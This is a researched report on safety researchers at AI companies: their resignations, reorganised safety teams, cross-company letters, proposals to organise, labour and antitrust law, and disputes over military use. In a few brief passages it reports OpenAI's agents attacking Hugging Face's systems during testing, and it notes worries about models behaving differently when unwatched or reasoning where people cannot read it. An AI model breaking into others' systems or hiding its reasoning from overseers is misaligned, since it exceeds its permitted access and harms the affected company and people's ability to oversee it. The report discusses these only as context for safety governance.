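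Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* reports that he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work. More computing power would therefore not have met his whole objection. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he appealed to the staff who stayed, saying he was counting on them to change the culture. He didn't call on others to follow him.

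Sutskever, who left that same week, gave no such reason and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Many people assumed that he privately agreed with Leike, which is a plausible inference from his part in Altman's dismissal but is unconfirmed.

Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, but they wanted it to rely more on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theories about future ones. They and Leike therefore disagreed about method as well as money. A company can test its current models thoroughly and still not know how to control much stronger ones, which was the problem Superalignment was meant to solve.

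The team's influence had depended heavily on Sutskever, who never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over computing power. Five sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start, and both could be true. A guaranteed budget, with a published formula and a director to enforce it, would have protected the team better than a famous co-leader did.

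OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, into other parts of its research. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for this because researchers who had worked apart from their colleagues would now work among them. He also thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical.

Staff kept leaving through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, according to Fortune (2024). He described those who left as "individually giving up" and did not think they had coordinated. On his account, the group lost nearly half its members through separate decisions rather than a walkout.

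### What became of the later teams

At the end of 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams (TechYes, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, 2023). Superalignment worked on future systems, Safety Systems worked on releasing current ones safely, and Preparedness assessed their dangers. OpenAI later added other teams and reorganised most of them.

| Team | What OpenAI did | What its leader did |
|---|---|---|
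| **Superalignment** | Dissolved it in May 2024 and moved staff into research | Leike joined Anthropic; Sutskever founded a company |
| **AGI Readiness** | Dissolved it in October 2024 and moved staff to other teams | Miles Brundage left to work independently |
| **Mission Alignment** | Dissolved it in February 2026 and reassigned staff | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist", then left in July 2026 |
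| **Safety Systems** | Placed it under a joint head of research and safety in July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left |

People's reasons for leaving differ. Brundage, who advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to run into trouble over research. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on his team, resigned soon afterwards and mentioned how the culture had changed since important colleagues left. In her case, at least, earlier departures contributed to the decision to leave.

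OpenAI presented the end of Mission Alignment as a routine reorganisation. It confirmed that the team's members had taken other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam accepted his new title and made no public protest. Similarly, in 2025 the head of Preparedness became an intern on a healthcare project at OpenAI and said he was glad to be building things again. Neither change was a split, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether such a move settles a disagreement, removes an awkward colleague or gives someone a job he prefers.

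OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 came closest to a deliberate choice of structure. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that all safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

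*OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Chen's argument works well for faults that researchers can correct during training. It is weaker when the only remedy is to wait, because Glaese now has to weigh a delay against research goals she is also responsible for. If she usually chooses speed, people above her may never learn which delays she rejected.

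Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation so closely that the two were probably connected, but the timing doesn't show whether he objected to the merger, lost a job he wanted to keep or had already planned to go. Executives with no safety role were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Brockman attributed their exits in August to a change in the company's focus. That month OpenAI also lost Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, after less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Because so many senior people were leaving at once, a list of safety exits alone doesn't show that safety staff were leaving unusually fast.

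### Three public resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 in a letter, writing that "the world is in peril". He named no decision that he opposed. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to Tech Brew (2026), the peril he meant went beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been in charge of safety for the whole company. The letter suggests that he found it hard to reconcile working there with his values, but it does not support the headlines that treated it as a verdict on Anthropic's safety.

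Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that users had told the chatbot things they would tell few people, and that a business built on advertising would have growing reasons to exploit this. She compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's. OpenAI says that it labels advertisements and does not let them influence answers, but this does not address Hitzig's objection that such promises would not last once revenue depended on breaking them. She clearly split with the company, but over manipulation and privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

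David Robinson had been much closer to OpenAI's decisions on dangerous models. In three and a half years there, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets the rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned at the end of September 2026, and The Atlantic published his essay on 3 October, two days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

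Robinson criticised *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports his proposals that AI companies use the safety expertise of other industries and that, before building much more capable systems, they develop the science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching.

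Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that some faults only appear after release, because nobody knows in advance how millions of people will use a system. Robinson's argument is strongest for faults that a company could not correct afterwards, such as losing control of a model. The Hugging Face attack also strengthens the argument, because it happened during testing, before the company could have learned anything from a release.

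OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring models earlier in training and pausing when it needed to slow down. It had paused some training that summer, after an attack. But Robinson was complaining about what the company did before something went wrong, so the pause fits his description of its culture.

His account also shows why someone with access may still leave. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but the pace of work made this nearly impossible. Writing safety reports gave him detailed knowledge of each model's risks but no authority to postpone a launch.

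### Investors and the cost of leaving

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. By September, it had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. At that valuation, a founder's 10% stake would have been worth $500 million on paper. Murati left OpenAI that September and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had released a product.

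Unvested equity is a weak reason for people this well known to stay. Fan and Nguyen describe venture capitalists whose fear of missing out on AI has grown to "irrational proportions" and who follow each other into the same companies. An ordinary safety researcher who can't raise a billion dollars can still join someone who has. Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems before Heidecke, left to help found Thinking Machines.

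Some of the new companies were more of a protest than others. Safe Superintelligence said it would build only a safe superintelligence and shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. This reads like a criticism of OpenAI, though Sutskever had praised the company when he left. Murati said only that she wanted time and space for her own exploration, and Thinking Machines set out to make AI systems that customers could adapt. Two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Investors evidently fund talented people regardless of their views on safety, which makes it easier to leave for any reason, including reasons unrelated to a safety decision.

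Investors' money also changes who leaves first. Investors most want to fund famous scientists and senior executives, who are often the people best able to win an argument over computing power. Sutskever's case shows how much a team can lose with one such person, although Superalignment lost his influence months before he had his own company. The public record contains no clear example of a safety leader who stayed and used an outside offer to win such an argument, but a successful threat to resign would probably have stayed private.

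### The company they leave behind

The departures in 2024 left OpenAI with fewer experienced people working on future risks, and Campbell's resignation suggests that they also discouraged some of those who stayed. Hirschman's argument about exit would lead us to expect both effects. It is harder to say how much caution OpenAI lost, because the team may already have had little influence if managers were refusing its requests.

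Resigning publicly can also achieve what staying did not. Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board announced the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. Altman was a member until that September. The timing suggests that embarrassment, which a quiet resignation would not have caused, played a part. But nobody has shown that the resignations led to the committee, and a board rebuilt after a crisis might have set one up anyway.

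Much of the caution that OpenAI lost moved elsewhere in the industry. TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024) reported Leike's new job within weeks of his exit. Anthropic could hire him because an earlier group had left OpenAI and built a company where he wanted to work. Anthropic also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and both companies most often cite competition as their reason for not slowing down alone.

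### A policy change without a walkout

In February 2026, Anthropic gave its own safety staff a reason to leave by dropping a commitment to pause the development of more dangerous models if it could not make them safe enough. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, but the version that took effect on 24 February omitted it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

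Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes, which the board had to approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could advise on the rewrite but not veto it, although it had chosen some of the directors who voted. Safety staff had no vote. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had become the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so he was responsible for upholding the old promise and was also one of the two people who could propose dropping it.

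Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models, and worried that without fixed limits the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. No Anthropic director, trustee or employee appears to have objected in public, and nobody is known to have given the change as a reason for resigning. Sharma had left 15 days before it took effect. He may have known about it, but his letter did not mention it. Jacob Coxon's resignation seven months later was about the direction of the whole industry.

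Leike's team had broken up over a promise that OpenAI never formally withdrew but, by most accounts, did not honour. Anthropic withdrew a promise openly, and its safety staff stayed. The rewrite took no budget or colleagues from them, and their own leaders had argued for it. It also followed from a belief many of them already held, that the world is safer if a careful company stays at the front. They may have agreed with the change. But anyone who disagreed had fewer places to go than Leike, who in 2024 could move to a rival he thought took safety more seriously. It was much less obvious in 2026 which rival an Anthropic researcher would see that way.

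## Staff acting together across companies

Changing employers does little for safety if no rival is more careful, but staff can still act together with people at rival companies. In 2026, researchers from competing AI companies signed the same letter, talked in private chats and began to discuss organisations that could call strikes.

### Why scarce researchers have leverage

Few people know how to train the most capable models, so a company that loses several of these people cannot quickly replace them. According to Curi, competition in 2025 drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even an intern was reportedly won over with a $20 million package from the coding company Cursor (Renbarger and Weber, 2026, *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*).

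A researcher's resignation hurts a company more if the researcher joins a competitor. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest competitor. If five researchers resign and this slows the company down by two months, it is still a month ahead. If the five then join the competitor and speed it up by two months, their old company is a month behind.

Managers therefore have reason to worry about what researchers think of them. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain the best researchers. But scarcity gives the same leverage to researchers who want faster releases or more computing power, so it favours caution only if enough researchers want caution.

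Staff at different companies also need to know what the others want. AI companies have largely let researchers post on X about the AI race, and even criticise their employers. A worried researcher can therefore see that colleagues and competitors' staff share her concern. In Granovetter's threshold model, people act once enough others have, so seeing these posts may be enough to make her speak too. OpenAI's dismissals in October gave its staff less reason to trust that they could speak freely.

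### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of nearly a dozen companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names, so they saw some risk in signing even a mild letter that several executives supported.

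The signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of their reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed stopping. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it was obviously good to have the option. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause.

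Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. He is probably right, but the wording that attracted so many people also makes it hard to tell what any of them would do if their own company refused to slow down.

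The letter is also weak evidence that staff pushed their leaders. Anthropic had already said in June that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Dario Amodei signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

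More people signed at companies whose leaders were more supportive. The researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures on the website by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| **Google DeepMind and related Google staff** | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

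Amodei's name made signing safer for Anthropic's staff, but the company also attracts people who worry about AI, so they might have signed in larger numbers even without his name.

Trask's percentages depend on whom he counts as an employee. He counted more than 26,000 at three companies. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, guessed in a post that thezvi quotes that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading companies. By then 1,386 people had signed, so her guess implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. On either estimate, at least nine in ten employees had not signed. Many may never have been asked, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Even so, "Pacing the Frontier" had far less support than the letter that brought Altman back in 2023, which was nearly unanimous.

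### Coxon's resignation and the group chats

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

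Like Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks backed Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the Cognitive Oversight team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quotes Marks, who wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour.

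Within days, employees of other companies also spoke up. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all. These endorsements made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer who had misunderstood the company. Employees could also voice his fear this way without accepting his conclusion that they should leave.

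Many had already said in private what Coxon wrote in his post. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Conger, describes a group chat of Anthropic employees that the newspaper had seen. "It's what we've all been saying," one member wrote after Coxon's post, and another said that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". The members of that chat therefore learned little about each other from his post. Colleagues outside the chat probably learned more, and the public certainly did.

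The longer version of the report in The Irish Times draws on accounts from a dozen employees of several companies. Nine said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been gathering since the Hugging Face attack in July to discuss what to do. Six said workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Two said some workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they had joined. Members of such chats probably know more worried colleagues than most employees do.

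Executives responded quickly. Altman told staff at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He may have started it before the resignation, so the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon or the colleagues who backed him prompted it.

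Some workers wanted an organisation that would last beyond that week's attention. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal project to seek stronger safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage. The Coalition could maintain a list of trusted contacts and an agreed plan for the next dispute, which are usually lost after a letter or a chat. Neither the New York Times report nor a later account by the blog Astral Codex Ten gives its membership, so it is hard to judge how much pressure it could apply.

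### A cancelled donation and two state bills

The best evidence that staff changed an executive's mind concerns political donations. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million and pledged another $25 million. OpenAI says they did so in a personal capacity.

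Some of OpenAI's researchers disliked the group's methods as well as its aims. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies working for the group's sister organisation offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. In May 2026, at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, employees pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

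On 1 June Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement to employees, according to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it had to be clear about how it was advocating for its positions. It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into the group's operations. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, was happy with the statement, and a colleague looked forward to showing it to congressional staff.

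Wolfe, Steele and another researcher, Gabriel Wu, also each gave $5,000 to Guardrails, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) reports these gifts and about $220,000 that people listing OpenAI as their employer gave directly to three candidates. By the end of June, Guardrails had received about $742,000, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million.

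At the end of September, The New York Times reported that the Brockmans would not make the second donation. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*, Brockman wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. The $25 million withheld from the super PAC was more than thirty times what Guardrails had received by June, so if employees' complaints led to the decision, they achieved far more than employees' donations did.

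Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited progressives, who he said had worked to make the super PAC toxic. "The pressure is working," he said. Both explanations could be true, because outside attacks on Leading the Future may have helped make it a distraction inside OpenAI. But Brockman mentioned the people at the company in his message, which is unusually direct evidence that their reaction counted.

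The concession was limited, because Brockman wrote only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and his first $25 million had already gone to Leading the Future. By 21 October the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting new rules to working more closely with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois on transparency and, at the last moment, one in California on independent audits. A spokesperson said OpenAI has plenty of internal debate but ultimately bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. The employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and OpenAI has a reason to deny that it gave in to them.

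### Separating staff pressure from other causes

In the summer and autumn of 2026, staff were protesting, models were breaking into other companies' systems, voters were turning against AI, and some executives were already worried. Any of these could have led a company to accept more regulation, so outsiders need evidence that fits one explanation better than the others.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
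|---|---|---|
| **Staff pressure** | Internal records in which executives cite staff objections before changing course | Brockman's message about the super PAC |
| **Safety incidents** | Changes soon after an incident, including at companies whose staff were quiet | OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack |
| **Public opinion** | Changes that follow polls, elections or attacks by politicians | Sources told Curi that executives had adapted to the backlash |
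| **Executives' own views** | Drafts or private statements from before staff began to campaign | Anthropic's call in June for the option to slow down |

OpenAI published its statement on political advocacy on 1 June, six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have prompted the statement. Staff pressure is the more likely cause, since the statement came shortly after the tense meeting with Lehane. But the company had also faced public criticism over the super PAC and might have issued a statement anyway.

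Nobody has published records of when OpenAI's policy staff first proposed supporting the California bill, what employees had said by then, or what arguments the policy staff gave their superiors. If the proposal came before any complaints, employees may only have encouraged a decision that managers had already made.

A company can also change course mainly because of outside criticism. Wiblin reports that after critics attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill online, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. He urged employees to object as well, but doesn't say how many did. If the public criticism was enough, similar criticism could explain some of the success that OpenAI's employees claim as their own.

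Executives gave up a donation and accepted state rules that would also bind competitors, both successes for staff, but in November they did not agree to the pause in training that some researchers wanted. Most plausibly, staff can win concessions that burden their company little or burden its rivals just as much. A long halt by one company would be a much harder test of their influence.

### The case for an organisation

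In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that researchers who want more caution should organise instead of resigning. Two or more employees could already make demands together as an informal group, without the majority support that an official union requires. The blog suggested the name "OpenAI Research Council" for people who find "union" too hostile.

The argument is that leading AI researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. A coffee chain can replace its baristas, so they need a strong law to protect them when they strike. If a dozen of these researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it to.

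Astral Codex Ten lists several things such a group could demand:

- a fair process before dismissals
- a deadline for giving independent evaluators the access that companies promised in September
- figures on how companies divide computing power and how fast AI is speeding up their research

An organisation of staff from different companies could also help managers whom the staff trust. Outsiders have little reason to believe a company's promise if nobody inside can enforce it. The promise would be more credible if employees who could see a breach had agreed to publicise it. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, such an organisation might at least have made the company explain the change to employees first.

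One proposal is for staff at rival companies to agree to refuse the same work. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a looped transformer, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so may do more of its reasoning where people cannot read it, and Altman says that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. If both groups agree to refuse, neither company has to worry that the other will build one first.

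A pact between two workforces would address the reason AI companies most often give for not slowing down alone. But it would cover only the companies whose staff take part, and the blog acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design. The blog expresses hope that such a pact could become an industry standard or the starting point of an international agreement.

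### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the right of seven non-union workers to walk out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

However, the act does not protect supervisors. Whatever their job title, people are supervisors if they use independent judgement, on the employer's behalf, to do any of several things, such as hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. The courts also exclude managerial employees, who have real discretion over company policy. A highly paid researcher with no such authority is covered, but Hubinger and Marks both lead teams and may well not be. Astral Codex Ten does not discuss this exclusion, although it could remove protection from many of the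 people with the most leverage.

Legal protection also depends on the cause. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to hand out a newsletter that, among other things, criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. Employees can therefore campaign on some political questions, but the court said that others are too remote from their interests as employees. Staffing of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers and the automation of researchers' own jobs all have a plausible connection to work, while a demand to stop training because the model might kill strangers has a much weaker one. Astral Codex Ten accepts that it probably wouldn't help to point out that the researchers would die too.

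Employees acting for a protected cause can still lose their protection because of the method they use. They may generally stop work altogether, but they may not hold a partial strike, in which they refuse one part of the job while doing the rest on full pay. The researchers who refuse to build a looped transformer but keep training other models would probably be holding a partial strike. To be better protected, they would have to stop all their work, including any safety work.

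Public criticism carries a similar risk. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their television station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. A researcher who calls her employer's model dangerous, without linking her criticism to a dispute about work, might also have no protection under the act. A whistleblower law could still protect her if she reported the danger through a route it covers.

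A company may also hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over their terms of work. Strikers who offer to return are still entitled to suitable vacancies, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere, so Astral Codex Ten is slightly wrong to say that the company can dismiss them because their jobs are filled. If the company provoked the strike by breaking labour law, strikers can normally reclaim their jobs even from the replacements. These two rules may matter little for researchers who are hard to replace.

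The blog argues that researchers can strike even without legal protection, because no company wants to lose dozens of them or explain this to the press. This seems right for famous researchers acting in large numbers. But in October OpenAI dismissed three respected specialists at once and accepted the bad publicity. The blog uses that case to argue for a union and says the accusations of leaking now seem to be false, though OpenAI has defended its decision.

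### Agreements between rival workforces

Antitrust law bans many agreements that restrict competition. Isaac and Conger report that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause. Employees have more freedom because the Clayton Act of 1914 exempts workers' organisations that pursue their own legitimate interests, and later laws and court decisions extended the exemption to many strikes and boycotts.

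That exemption covers a union only if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups, a condition the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). Four years later, in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3*, the Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined local manufacturers and contractors in shutting out equipment made elsewhere. Each group profited, but the union could not extend its immunity to the businesses.

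The looped-transformer pact is therefore legally safest if the two workforces arrange it without their managers. If Altman quietly encouraged his researchers to call their friends at Anthropic, a court might see an agreement between two competitors with their employees as go-betweens. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges in a footnote that, partly for this reason, its example may be borderline legal.

Even if no managers took part, a judge could ask whether a pact on how to design a model serves the employees' interests as workers. It might, if the pact concerned a design that would automate their jobs. The exemption would be less certain if they sought only to protect the public. None of these old decisions concerned anything like an AI laboratory, so lawyers cannot predict the answer with much confidence.

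The blog plays down this uncertainty, arguing that a court case could outlast the time left until AGI, that the publicity would help and that any penalties would probably be weak. This argument may appeal to a movement that expects AGI within a few years, but the individual researchers whom a company sued or dismissed would suffer most of the harm.

### Union efforts at Google

Google's staff have tried both an informal union and a traditional one. In January 2021 more than 200 workers at Google and its parent company launched the informal one, the Alphabet Workers Union, in the United States and Canada. They didn't seek a majority vote first, and they opened membership to contractors. The union can publicise problems and support its members, but Google does not have to bargain with it unless it is formally recognised. Astral Codex Ten recommends a model close to this one, and the Alphabet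 Workers Union shows that a small group can start such a union at a large technology company.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff had been seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of Google's military ties. They wanted a union because earlier protests had not changed the company's course. Under this report's definitions, this was a split over a safety-relevant decision, since Google had also dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons.

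British law lets workers win union recognition even if their employer refuses, as long as the union has enough support. This form of recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not by itself give DeepMind's staff a say over which customers may use a model. A lawful strike must also be mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of duties. A researcher might argue that work on a weapons contract changes her duties, but a strike to stop Google selling a finished model to an army would be much harder to defend.

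### Objections to giving staff more power

Researchers know more than the public about what their models can do, but this doesn't make them experts on the consequences of slowing down. If staff halted training at OpenAI and Anthropic while less cautious companies continued, they might only change which company was ahead. Researchers are also unelected. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies had become inconsistent, opposing some rules and later supporting them, and a source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. But a White House official called the company an incredible partner, so people on the administration's side did not all agree that staff had done harm.

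Defenders can answer that executives and investors are not elected either, and have much more money at stake than most employees. But employees with large shareholdings are not neutral either, and Astral Codex Ten's plan deliberately appeals to employees' self-interest. It suggests starting with the issue of automation because researchers who do not worry about AI safety may still want to keep their jobs. Once these researchers have joined, the staff organisation may oppose automation that would improve safety testing, or drop its demand for a pause if managers guarantee everyone's pay.

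A larger membership could also make an organisation less cautious. By Trask's count, only 3.3% of OpenAI's employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", so an official union there would need about fifteen times as many supporters to win a majority. If most of the new members cared more about their shares than about a pause, they could outvote the union's founders. A small informal group avoids this problem, but managers can more easily dismiss it as unrepresentative.

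Staff may lose this leverage as AI takes over more of their work. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of the code added to Anthropic's software, and Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Suppose a strike by 50 researchers would delay a model by six months. If AI systems can do two thirds of their work, the delay shrinks to two months, and managers may decide to wait it out.

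Staff who check the AI's work could keep their leverage for longer, or even gain some, because a company that requires human approval cannot proceed without them. But a company under pressure could drop the requirement. A threat to strike would give managers another reason to automate research quickly, including the work of the staff trying to slow it down.

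## Unity and division over government demands

A government can also try to change what an AI company does by offering a contract, threatening a penalty or passing a law. Whether staff then side with their employer depends largely on what the government wants and what managers are defending.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Most employees heard of it only in early 2018. By April more than 3,000 had signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai that Google should not be in the business of war. About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that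 ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Staff had split with their managers, who then became more cautious. But Google gave up little by leaving. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though Google hoped for much larger ones, and the Pentagon did not threaten to punish the company. Other contractors carried on with the work.

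Google's leaders had made the promise on their own authority, so they could withdraw it. In late 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis argued in a joint post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

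### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic, by contrast, had sought military customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human involvement. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block banned uses.

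In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable, so this objection might not apply to future models.

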